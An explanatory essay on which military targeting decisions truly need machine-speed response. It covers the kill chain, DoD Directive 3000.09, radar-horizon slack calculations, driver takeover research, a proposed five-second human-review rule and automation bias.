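# Which Military Decisions Need Machine-Speed Response, and Which Leave Time for Human Authorization

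## The kill chain and the decisions above it

An autonomous weapon can pick out and attack targets with no further human action once a person switches it on. Navies have used such weapons against incoming missiles for decades, and armies are now adding the same abilities to drones. Governments, officers and campaigners disagree about how many people should have to approve an attack by these weapons, and when.

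Much of the case for requiring several approvers rests on a worry about who controls an army. A ruler who wants to turn soldiers on a rival or on the public needs their cooperation, and pilots, gunners and staff officers can refuse, stall or tell a newspaper. With automated weapons, one leader or a small group with the right access could command a large force without that cooperation. Requiring several people in different posts to confirm an order before it takes effect would restore part of this check.

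The standard objection to human authorization is that it takes too long. A missile can reach a ship before officers finish conferring, and an enemy whose weapons don't need human approval may fire first. Pentagon planners raised a similar concern in April 2026, when they revised the doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure US forces use to choose targets. They wrote that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also warned that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report published by NDTV, disclosed the revision.

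The objection also concerns rivals. Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, quotes Ross Coffman, a retired US Army general, who believes that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want machines to replace human decision-makers. His example is a sensor that detects movement and a connected weapon that then fires by itself. Such a weapon is fast but resembles a landmine, which Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, cites in the same article as a warning because a mine cannot tell friend from foe. It is also not obvious that an enemy's having such weapons leaves less time to decide whether to attack them. The objection is stronger when an enemy weapon is already on its way. The claim about speed therefore needs testing against particular decisions, and the smallest useful unit is a single strike.

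### One strike in six steps

The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. US doctrine divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an army is hunting a truck that fires rockets and hides in a wood between salvos.

1. Find: a drone's camera picks up a warm shape under the trees, about the size of a truck.
2. Fix: analysts compare the shape with other images, conclude that it is the launcher and not a farmer's lorry, and work out its coordinates.
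3. Track: the truck drives off, and the drone's crew keep the camera on it so that the coordinates stay current.
4. Target: officers choose a weapon, look for civilians nearby and check the attack against the law and their orders. Someone with the authority then says yes or no.
5. Engage: an artillery crew receives the order and fires, and the shell flies to the truck.
6. Assess: the drone's crew look at what remains and report whether the launcher can still fire. If it can, the army strikes again.

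*The AI-enhanced kill chain* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2022) divides the chain differently, into five stages, with the preparation of forces as a separate stage. The number of stages matters little. The important point for the dispute about speed is that approval takes up only part of the target step, and sensors, weapons and other people's work take up the rest.

That other work can take many people. The Ploughshares Monitor cites a journalist's figure of 45 people to process what one RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, sends back from a mission. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Software could therefore save a good deal of time without changing the approval step. Shortening the finding and fixing can give the approver more slack, meaning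 the time left for people after sensors, computers and weapons have done their work. But if commanders use the saved time to carry out more strikes per day, the approver gains none of it.

The value of human approval also depends on the accuracy of the earlier steps. On August 29, 2021, US forces mistook a car in Kabul for a bomber's, struck it from a drone, and killed civilians. People made the final decision, but the mistake occurred in the fix step, and a second officer approving the strike from the same pictures might not have caught it.

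### Who decides what

Higher-level decisions, sometimes made long before a strike, determine what the people in the kill chain may do. US and allied forces usually make the following decisions, listed from widest to narrowest.

| Decision | What it settles | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Going to war | Whether to fight, against whom and for what aim | Head of state or government, in many countries with the legislature's consent |
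| Planning a campaign | Which forces do what, where and in what order | The theatre commander and staff; the defence minister or head of government approves the plan |
| Setting rules of engagement | When, where and against what forces may fire, and who must ask whom | Political leaders and the top military command; commanders lower down may tighten the rules |
| Choosing targets | What forces may attack, and with what limits on harm to civilians | The commander of the joint force or a delegate, with advice from intelligence officers and lawyers; sensitive cases go higher |
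| Engaging one target | Whether to fire at this object now | The commander who holds authority for the strike; in close combat, the pilot, gunner or squad leader |
| Intercepting an incoming weapon | Whether to shoot down something already on its way | A ship's captain or watch officer, or an air-defence crew, sometimes by switching on an automatic mode |

The details vary by country. In the United States, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have ordered many operations without a declaration. Nuclear retaliation doesn't fit the table well because only the president can order it, even though it may respond to weapons already in flight, as an interception does.

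Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces in what circumstances, and within what limits, they may begin or continue to fight. For the rocket truck, they might let a crew fire at any launcher it sees launching, require a senior officer's approval if the truck is next to a village, and forbid any shot across a border. US rules also preserve a unit's right to defend itself against an attack or a clear intention to attack. Lawyers and commanders can debate these rules for weeks before anyone fires.

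Rules of engagement are a form of advance authorization, in which people approve a class of engagements beforehand and set limits on such things as place, time, type of target or number. A gunner who fires within a second or two under such rules is not acting alone, because several people have already agreed that a shot of this kind is allowed, though they have not looked at the particular object in the gunner's sights. Objecting to approval of each shot by several people therefore does not rule out having them approve a class of shots in advance.

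Militaries choose targets in two ways. In deliberate targeting, staff select and review targets before a mission. For example, intelligence officers might study a bridge, lawyers clear it, and a commander put it on a list. In dynamic targeting, forces find or change targets during operations, as with the truck in the wood. A delay in approval matters far more for the truck because, unlike the bridge, it may be gone by the next day.

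Reports of very fast campaigns often blur the two. Schogol reports that, according to a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, US forces in the 2026 fighting against Iran relied on AI to hit 2,000 separate targets with more than 2,000 munitions in four days. A single officer reviewing those targets one at a time would have had less than three minutes for each. But several officers can review targets at the same time, and they can approve fixed targets before the first aircraft takes off, so the rate of strikes alone does not show how long anyone had to consider each one.

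### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system fires only after that person approves, and on the loop when the system fires unless that person stops it. For example, when a gun defends a base against drones, a crew in the loop must confirm each target or group of targets before the gun shoots. With the crew on the loop, the gun shoots as targets come within range, and the crew can stop it. If the operator looks away or the radio link fails, a gun that needs approval doesn't fire, while one that doesn't keeps firing. A veto is useful only if the operator has time to notice a mistake and act on it.

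Neither phrase specifies how much one approval covers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines "semi-autonomous" weapons as those that attack only targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole type of tank. The weapon may then choose when to fire. So a system that most people would describe as having a human in the loop may destroy a dozen vehicles on one human decision.

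Officials use the terms loosely. According to NDTV, the April 2026 targeting doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and planners foresee a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would put people on the loop at most. When Bloomberg asked about it, a Pentagon official replied that the department keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but did not specify which decisions are critical.

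### Directive 3000.09 and its defensive exemption

US policy uses neither phrase as its test. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the same was true of the earlier version.

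Some of the detailed requirements make the standard more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further operator input. Operators need a clear view of the system's status and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts.

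For autonomous weapons the department goes further and requires three senior officials to agree before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must agree again before the weapon goes into operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that its design takes account of risks to anything that is not a target. They approve a type of weapon and a way of using it, while commanders and the rules of engagement govern particular shots. The Pentagon thus already accepts approval by several people at a stage when no missile is in the air.

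The senior review has exceptions, and the most important for the argument about speed covers weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack is one with more weapons at once than the defence can engage one after another. The exemption is narrow:

- An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it.
- The weapon may select only materiel, which means equipment and not people as such, though a crewed aircraft would presumably count as equipment.
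- Its task must be local defence of an installation with people in it, or of a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.

The exemption from senior review covers a gun that shoots down missiles to protect a destroyer's crew, but not a swarm of drones that crosses a border to hunt for tanks, no matter how little time its commander claims to have. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment.

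The directive sets no threshold in seconds or minutes for when an attack becomes time-critical, and its glossary does not define the term. Not all of its exceptions depend on speed. One covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against materiel targets, whether or not the attack is time-critical or threatens anyone's life.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" if just one of the senior officials who would otherwise take part requests it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls this a significant loophole that survived from the 2012 version. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. The department may have been building nothing that needed one, or it may have interpreted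 the exceptions broadly. Outsiders can hardly tell, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes. Congress could learn more under a provision, summarised in the AI legislation database ETO AGORA, that would require the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration.

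The directive may soon change. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, and a March primer from the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 revision as the latest. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the secretary of war (a secondary title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year. The deadline passed on September 3, and by early October no reliable public report of a new version had appeared.

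Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the signing to ask how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the human judgment of commanders and operators. A Senate panel has since approved its own provisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for keeping the directive's categories and updating them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The directive covers only weapon systems, which arguably leaves out stand-alone software that finds and ranks targets for a separate weapon. Under the CSIS proposal, regulators would review the whole sequence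 from find to assess, including the steps that determine what the approver sees and how long they have to look at it.

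## How to calculate the time available for a decision

Anyone who knows the distances and speeds involved can work out roughly how long an approver has. The calculation has four steps.

1. Fix the first usable warning, the earliest moment at which somebody knows enough to take a sensible step, even if that step is only to wake the captain.
2. Fix the last useful moment, the latest point at which the action would still do its job. For an interception, that comes shortly before impact. For the rocket truck in the wood, it comes when the truck drives out of sight. The interval between the first warning and the last useful moment is the time available.
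3. Subtract the time that machines use up in tracking the target, computing, passing messages and flying the weapon to where it has to be.
4. Call the rest slack, and compare it with the time needed, which is how long people take to notice, understand, consult, decide and pass on the order.

Nuclear engineers make a similar calculation. In an analysis published by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, engineers modelled a pressurised-water reactor after several kinds of failure, including the loss of its normal feedwater, to find the latest time at which an operator could act by hand and still keep the plant within its safety limits. Operators needed less time than they had, and the analysts counted the difference as margin. If the window is too short for an operator, designers have to install automatic protection or change the system. Unlike a reactor operator, a gunner faces an enemy who will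 try to shorten the window.

Deciding what counts as "usable" in the first step takes judgment. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The naval-history website Station HYPO gives a timeline of the attack. At 20:55 the ship's radar operator found the plane 70 nautical miles (130 km) away. At 21:02 the plane locked its radar on to the ship, and the operator asked the officer responsible for the ship's defence for permission to warn the pilot. The officer answered, "No, wait." The pilot launched his first missile at 21:07, two minutes before impact, and a lookout who saw the launch mistook it for a distant vessel.

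The crew had about seven minutes from the lock-on and two minutes from the launch. Because Iraq and the United States were not at war, the lock-on alone did not settle whether to shoot at the plane, but it was reason enough to radio the pilot and probably to get the ship's defences ready. The slack for each decision therefore depended on when the crew got the first warning they could use to make it.

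### A missile coming over the horizon

Sea-skimming missiles fly a few metres above the waves so that the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar for as long as possible. The distance from a point at height h to its horizon is about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar beams slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by setting R to about 8,500 km, a third more than the real radius. With h in metres, the distance in kilometres is then 4.12 × √h.

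The radar and the missile each have a horizon, and the radar can first see the missile when the two meet, so the distances add up. For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile flying at 5 m:

4.12 × (√20 + √5) = 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) ≈ 28 km

A missile flying at 280 m/s, somewhat below the speed of sound, covers 28 km in about 100 seconds. At 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, it takes 33 seconds. The crew has less time than this to decide, though people often quote such figures as the decision time.

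The last useful moment to intercept a missile comes before impact, because debris from a very short-range interception could damage the ship, as Douglas Ousborne warned in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. This example therefore assumes that the interceptor must meet the missile at least 2 km from the ship. Ousborne also wrote that better radars would cut the time to form a track, a reliable estimate of the missile's position and course, from several seconds to less than one. The table uses four seconds for an older radar to form a track, two seconds for computing and launching, and an average interceptor speed of 500 m/s. These are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any particular ship.

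| Seconds | Missile at 280 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to ship | 99 | 33 |
| From horizon to 2 km out (time available) | 92 | 30 |
| Forming a track | −4 | −4 |
| Computing and launching | −2 | −2 |
| Interceptor's flight to 2 km | −4 | −4 |
| **Slack** | **82** | **20** |

The same sum as a formula is:

slack = (D − d) / v − d / u − m

Here D is the detection range, d the closest acceptable interception distance, v the incoming missile's speed, u the interceptor's average speed, and m the time for tracking, computing and launching. Ousborne uses "reaction time" for the whole period from detection to the interceptor's launch, including the computer's work, while slack is only the time available for the crew to think.

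Twenty seconds is enough to press a button but almost certainly too little to consult anyone off the ship. How well a person can judge in that time depends on what the screen shows and what the person has to decide. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. On the assumptions above, even the faster missile leaves room for five seconds if it comes alone, but a crew facing ten missiles at once would have to divide the 20 seconds among them.

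### More warning or a second shot

Raising the radar buys time. Putting it at 40 m instead of 20 m extends the horizon to about 35 km and adds nine seconds against the faster missile. Putting it on an aircraft at 3,000 m makes a much bigger difference:

4.12 × (√3,000 + √5) ≈ 235 km

Slack against the faster missile then rises from 20 seconds to more than four minutes, and against the slower one to more than 13 minutes, minus a few seconds to send the data to the ship. The figures in CSIS's *Extending the Horizon* (2021) fit the same rule. Against a target flying at 300 feet (about 90 m), a sensor 10 feet off the ground has a range of about 25 nautical miles. A sensor on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet has a range of 144 nautical miles, and one on an aircraft at 60,000 feet has a range of about 323.

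These are geometric limits, and real radars may do worse. A small missile is hard to pick out against waves or a coastline, and the aircraft has to be in the air when the attack comes. Warning also cannot begin before launch. If the enemy fires from 60 km away, the faster missile arrives in 71 seconds, however far the aircraft can see. Satellites that detect the heat of a launch can give warning from that moment, regardless of the horizon, but they detect large ballistic missiles far better than small sea-skimming ones.

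Early warning also helps more if the ship can fire at a missile its own radar cannot see. The US Navy and Army tested this in the 1990s. *Mountain Top* (1997), an article on the tests, describes a network of aircraft that would find a cruise missile, track it and guide interceptors launched by ships or land units below. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, the experiment validated the "potential to engage a cruise missile beyond the line-of-sight" of existing ground-based radars. With such a network, the first interception attempt happens further from the ship, which leaves more time for another if the first fails.

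The wish for another attempt uses up slack. Atkinson and Kress, in *Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, analyse a tactic called shoot-look-shoot, in which the defender fires, checks whether the shot worked, and fires again only if it did not. To see what this costs, work backwards from the last useful moment for the 850 m/s missile:

- The second interceptor needs four seconds to reach the meeting point 2 km out, so it must leave when the missile is 5.4 km away.
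- If the crew and their sensors need five seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit, the first meeting must happen at about 9.7 km.
- The first interceptor takes 19 seconds to fly that far, and the missile covers another 16 km in the meantime.
- The first launch must therefore come when the missile is 26 km away, less than two seconds after it crosses the horizon.

Tracking, computing and launching already take six seconds, so the ship has no time for a second shot even if no person is involved. An interceptor averaging 1,000 m/s would allow a second shot and leave the crew about nine seconds to decide. Against the slower missile, the original interceptor is fast enough, and allowing for a second shot cuts the slack only from 82 seconds to 68.

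Pryluk, Shima and Golan, in *Shoot-Shoot-Look for an Air Defense System*, acknowledge that time constraints can make shoot-look-shoot impractical, and study a method that fires both interceptors before checking the result. In the example, a ship that fires two interceptors together keeps its 20 seconds of slack. It also uses the second interceptor when the first would have been enough, which matters if more missiles are on the way. A navy can gain decision time by using more ammunition, faster interceptors or aircraft.

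### Imposed and chosen deadlines

An imposed deadline comes from physics or the enemy's actions, such as the arrival of a missile. A chosen deadline comes from one's own posture, plan or desired tempo, and whoever chose it could change it. If a commander wants 50 bridges and depots destroyed before dawn, dawn is a chosen deadline, because the bridges will still be there in the afternoon.

A commander's earlier decisions can set the deadline that a subordinate later faces. A captain with a missile 28 km away cannot change the height of the radar mast, but the admiral chose to send the ship close to a hostile shore without a radar aircraft overhead. Ousborne notes that nearness to such shores cuts warning time. The admiral may have had good reasons, such as protecting a landing or escorting tankers through a strait. Still, the admiral made that decision days earlier, when several people had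 time to consider it, and a 20-second deadline was a foreseeable result.

Advocates of speed can fairly reply that competition forces deadlines on armies that would otherwise set their own. If one army takes an hour to go from spotting a gun to shelling it and its enemy takes five minutes, the slower army will lose guns. But if a person's approval takes two of the 60 minutes, removing it leaves 58. The army would gain more by relaying coordinates faster, keeping guns closer to the front, or moving its own guns before the enemy can fire back.

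Some deadlines are also uncertain. The army hunting the rocket truck does not know when the driver will leave, so it can only estimate its last useful moment to fire as a range of times. A weapon that its crew can redirect in flight gives them a second chance to decide, because the deadline for aborting the strike is later than the deadline for launching it. If a missile takes four minutes to reach the truck and stays in radio contact, an officer can still call it off when a school bus pulls up.

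### Three tests and a criterion

Three questions help identify the decisions for which speed is a real constraint. Who or what sets the deadline? What is lost by waiting, and can it be recovered? Could people make the decision earlier in a general form? The table applies these questions to four cases.

| Decision | Who or what sets the deadline? | What is lost by waiting? | Could people decide earlier? |
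|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile heading for a ship | The missile's arrival | Perhaps the ship and its crew, for good | Yes, by approving fire at fast incoming objects within a set area and period |
| Hitting a rocket truck that has just fired | The driver, who will move on | A chance to hit it, which may come again, though the truck may fire first | Partly, for example for launchers seen firing well away from houses |
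| Hitting a bridge on a target list | The attacker's own timetable | Usually some hours | Yes, before the mission |
| Answering a missile strike that has already landed | Mostly the government that was attacked | Surprise, and perhaps some targets that can move | In outline, through plans |

The time available for a decision depends partly on whether a missed chance will come again. A sunk ship is lost for good, but an army that misses a launcher truck today may find it again tomorrow. The last useful moment for destroying the truck may therefore be days away, with many chances in between. Because the truck's next salvo may kill people, a commander has to weigh the harm expected before the next chance against the risk of hitting the wrong vehicle.

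From here on, a decision counts as needing machine speed only if it meets two conditions: its slack is shorter than the time a person needs, and advance authorization cannot cover it better. The decision to fire a ship's automatic gun may meet the first condition but not the second if the captain switched the gun on after a warning and limited it to fast objects approaching the ship. Ousborne argued that operators should manage their weapons through "preestablished doctrine" instead of trying to react to each threat in real time.

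Advance authorization is only as reliable as the description it uses to identify threats. Very few harmless objects fly towards a warship at 850 m/s and 5 m above the sea, so a rule that authorizes fire on anything matching that description is fairly safe. A rule for slow aircraft is much harder to write because airliners could also match it, and Ousborne lists dense commercial air traffic among the difficulties of operating near land. Slow aircraft usually leave more time for a person to check, though.

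The hardest cases combine little slack with a target that nobody can safely describe in advance, such as one armed man in a crowded street. In these cases the criterion does not by itself justify handing the decision to a machine, because the machine would have to make a distinction that its commanders could not put into a rule. If only a chance to attack is at stake, commanders can hold fire.

### How seconds turn into a general rule

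Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, recently argued for automatic responses to fast threats in a podcast episode, which *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) covered on March 7. The Pentagon had been negotiating with the AI company Anthropic, which did not want its models used in fully autonomous weapons. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael described a hypothetical case in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argued that a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to hit, and that an automatic response in space would carry little risk. He also mentioned a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep.

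Both are good candidates for automatic defence because the deadline is imposed, the loss may be permanent, and people can approve the response beforehand. According to Michael, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but he rejected the use of exceptions because he could not predict what the military would need over 20 years. The Pentagon then insisted on "all lawful use". Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

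His reason for the broader term concerns contracts rather than time, though it may be sensible for a buyer who doesn't want to renegotiate every year. The 90 seconds support the case for automatic interception, but "all lawful use" also covers weapons that search for targets over hours or days. Michael said the military was working on different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk, which is closer to judging each decision separately than the contract term suggests.

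A weapon's speed sets the deadline for defending against it, but not for every decision in a war. A missile flying at 1,700 m/s, five times the speed of sound, covers 1,000 km in about ten minutes, so people have no longer than that to intercept it or take shelter. The government can take longer to choose its reply, because its forces can attack the launch site that night or the following week, after ministers have met and analysts have confirmed who fired. The two deadlines are the same only if the incoming attack could destroy the government's ability to reply, which is why nuclear weapons need separate treatment.

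Reports of faster kill chains can also lead readers to mistake the time an army took to fire for the time it had. Suppose a new system cuts the sensor-to-shooter time, the time from detecting a target to firing on it, from an hour to five minutes. The army may have had much longer, for instance if the target was a parked launcher that stayed put until evening.

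## How long a person needs to judge a machine's recommendation

Whether the slack is enough depends on the person's task. People can react to a cue in a second or two, but judging whether the cue is right takes longer, and the extra time depends on what they already know and what there is to check. Research on weapons operators is thin, so the best measurements come from drivers who have to take back control from an automated car.

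### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Situational awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around them. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, divides it into three levels. Suppose an air-defence console recommends firing at an aircraft.

1. Perceiving: the operator sees a contact 40 km away, at a height of 5,000 m and a speed of 200 m/s.
2. Understanding: the contact is climbing along a civil air route and sending an airliner's identification code, so it is probably an airliner.
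3. Projecting: if it keeps to the route, it will pass well south of the base in about three minutes.

Each level depends on the one before. An operator who has seen the contact but has not connected it with the air route cannot tell where it is likely to go. If the recommendation to fire arrives before the operator has done any of this, the operator must either do it in the time left or trust the machine.

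### What drivers grasp in a few seconds

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, 2019) collected 129 studies that timed how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after an alarm or a sudden hazard. In one experiment, drivers braked on average 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In another, they took 19.8 seconds, but the car had given them a 60-second countdown, so the figure probably reflects how long they felt free to take. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they could hear or feel the alarm, and when they had been through a takeover earlier in the same experiment. Holding a phone or tablet slowed them.

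Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They report that drivers in Zhang's collection took an average of 2.72 seconds to regain control from an automated vehicle. They count a driver as back in control at the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than 10%. A driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. The researchers also warn against planning around the average, because some drivers take far longer.

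In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured what people had understood, whether or not they had acted. They showed 34 volunteers animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road with four or six other cars. After each clip, the volunteers placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

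The volunteers could get the lanes about right after three seconds. They stopped improving at counting the cars after about seven seconds and at placing them after about 12, but their judgments of speed were still getting better at 20 seconds. Predicting what would happen next depends on judging speed, so that ability came last. Whether the volunteers felt they had had enough time did not predict how well they did. Lu and his co-authors think real drivers may need longer, because the volunteers were mostly young people at an engineering university who had no distractions and knew what the test would ask.

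A simulator study, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, came closer to testing projection. It compared drivers who kept control throughout with drivers who took it back 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before they reached a possible hazard that they could not yet see. Drivers who had kept control detected nearly 40% more hazards than those with four seconds' warning. Drivers taking back control needed at least eight seconds of warning to match those who had kept it.

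Car designers therefore allow drivers much more than their reaction time. In experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, researchers recommended 5 to 15 seconds of warning, on average about six seconds more than drivers took to respond. But drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm.

### From the driving seat to the weapons console

These figures apply only partly to weapons. A radar displays a contact's speed as a number, so an operator may see at a glance what Lu's volunteers were still working out after 20 seconds. Operators are also trained, and they are on watch rather than playing a game on a tablet. But they look at symbols that show a computer's interpretation, while a driver can see the road.

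Drivers who hear an alarm rarely need to ask whether it is right, because slowing down is usually safe. Operators who receive a recommendation to fire also have to judge whether it is right, and people can die whether or not they fire. The driving figures are therefore better read as a minimum for an operator who starts with no knowledge of the scene.

Operators can do much of the judging before a recommendation appears. An operator who has followed a contact for ten minutes may need only a few seconds to judge the recommendation. The crew of the USS Stark had the Iraqi plane on radar for 12 minutes before the plane fired. If a console shows contacts as they appear, and not only when the software recommends firing, operators can do most of their thinking before time runs short.

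### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. In the group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik explains the reasoning through a hypothetical naval officer whose console recommends, with 94% confidence, attacking a boat. The officer approves the attack after having time to read the number but not to ask what accounts for the other 6%.

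Five seconds falls between her lower and upper limits. The lower limit comes from the driving research. She writes that people cannot build even minimal awareness in less than roughly three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds. The upper limit comes from studies of combat identification, in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification markedly worse.

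The rule would cover lethal decisions against people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical. It would exclude weapons that shoot at projectiles, such as guns that shoot down mortar shells and the Trophy and Iron Fist systems, which protect armoured vehicles from rockets and anti-tank missiles. In those cases, she argues, physics sets the time available, which makes it an imposed deadline. The rule would allow commanders' waivers and let the services require more than five seconds where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026), who lead Americans for Responsible Innovation and two allied groups, have since made a broader request, asking Congress to use the annual defence bill to keep humans in control of lethal decisions.

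Viteznik concedes that the five-second delay would be a disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons fire at machine speed. The disadvantage looks small, however, because five seconds is less than 2% of a five-minute kill chain, and she already excludes most of the cases in which five seconds would decide the outcome.

A more serious criticism is that people can take in very little in five seconds. Lu's volunteers were still getting better at counting and placing cars after that, and the simulator drivers needed eight seconds to anticipate hidden hazards. The ten-second limit also rests on a doubtful inference, because it treats a long look as equivalent to old data. An operator who studies a live picture for 15 seconds still sees current positions.

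The wording leaves gaps as well:

- If ten recommendations arrive together, ten five-second windows can run at once, leaving one operator half a second for each. Congress could prevent this by requiring five seconds of one person's attention per target.
- It is unclear whether the weapon must wait for a yes or may fire once five seconds pass without a no.
- The commander who can waive the rule may also be the one pressing for a faster tempo.
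- An officer reviewing a parked launcher, with hours to spare, might treat the legal minimum as the normal amount.

### Automation bias

Extra seconds help only if people use them to question the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. The paper's cases include accidents with Tesla's driver-assistance software and with US air defences. The best-known US air-defence accidents happened in 2003, when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment.

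*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of partly or wholly obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as their own country's or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The study randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in training.

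Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. There were only two possible answers, so if right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice contradicted a participant's first answer about half the time, and people may have given way in almost half of those disagreements. They had some reason to, since in practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit they had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing.

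When the advice came from an algorithm, people with a moderate background in AI switched most often. Their estimated rate of switching was 25%, compared with 20% among people with the least background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it. Harder rounds, which allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, raised switching by about three percentage points. That is consistent with time pressure increasing deference, but the reduced view of the aircraft may account for much of the increase.

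Switching answers is sometimes right, because good advice should change people's minds. Among participants who did badly in practice and knew the least about AI, about half of the switches that affected accuracy corrected an error, and the other half replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those who also did badly in practice but knew the most about AI, close to 70% were corrections. Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI. The experiment gives this some support, but it compared people whose knowledge of AI already differed, and it did not train anyone.

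These results don't show how often a trained operator would approve a bad strike. The participants were members of the public, and they committed to an answer before seeing the advice. An operator who sees the machine's recommendation first may find it easier to accept.

### The chocolate factory

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, doubt that people can check machines at all in a fast war. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* borrows a scene from the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they start hiding unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt sped up again.

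Hill and Gerras expect the same of officers who receive AI recommendations faster than they can examine them. To clear the queue, the officers approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without proper scrutiny, or change the software's settings without permission so that it shows them less or automates more decisions. Officially, a person still approves every strike, but the result is at best "an illusion of human control". Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target from an AI-generated list and felt like no more than "a stamp of approval".

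In research on hiring, people judged a job applicant less capable of complex thought and emotion when they believed an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had picked the applicant. If the same happens with targets, giving the approver more time may not prevent it.

Hill and Gerras limit their argument to high-intensity war, and it depends on recommendations arriving at a pace nobody can slow down. That fits a crew facing dozens of incoming drones, but not a staff with a list of bridges. If software proposes 60 fixed targets a day and a careful check takes 20 minutes, the checks take 20 hours, which three officers can share. If only one officer is free, the commander can attack fewer targets that day, because the rest will still be there the next day.

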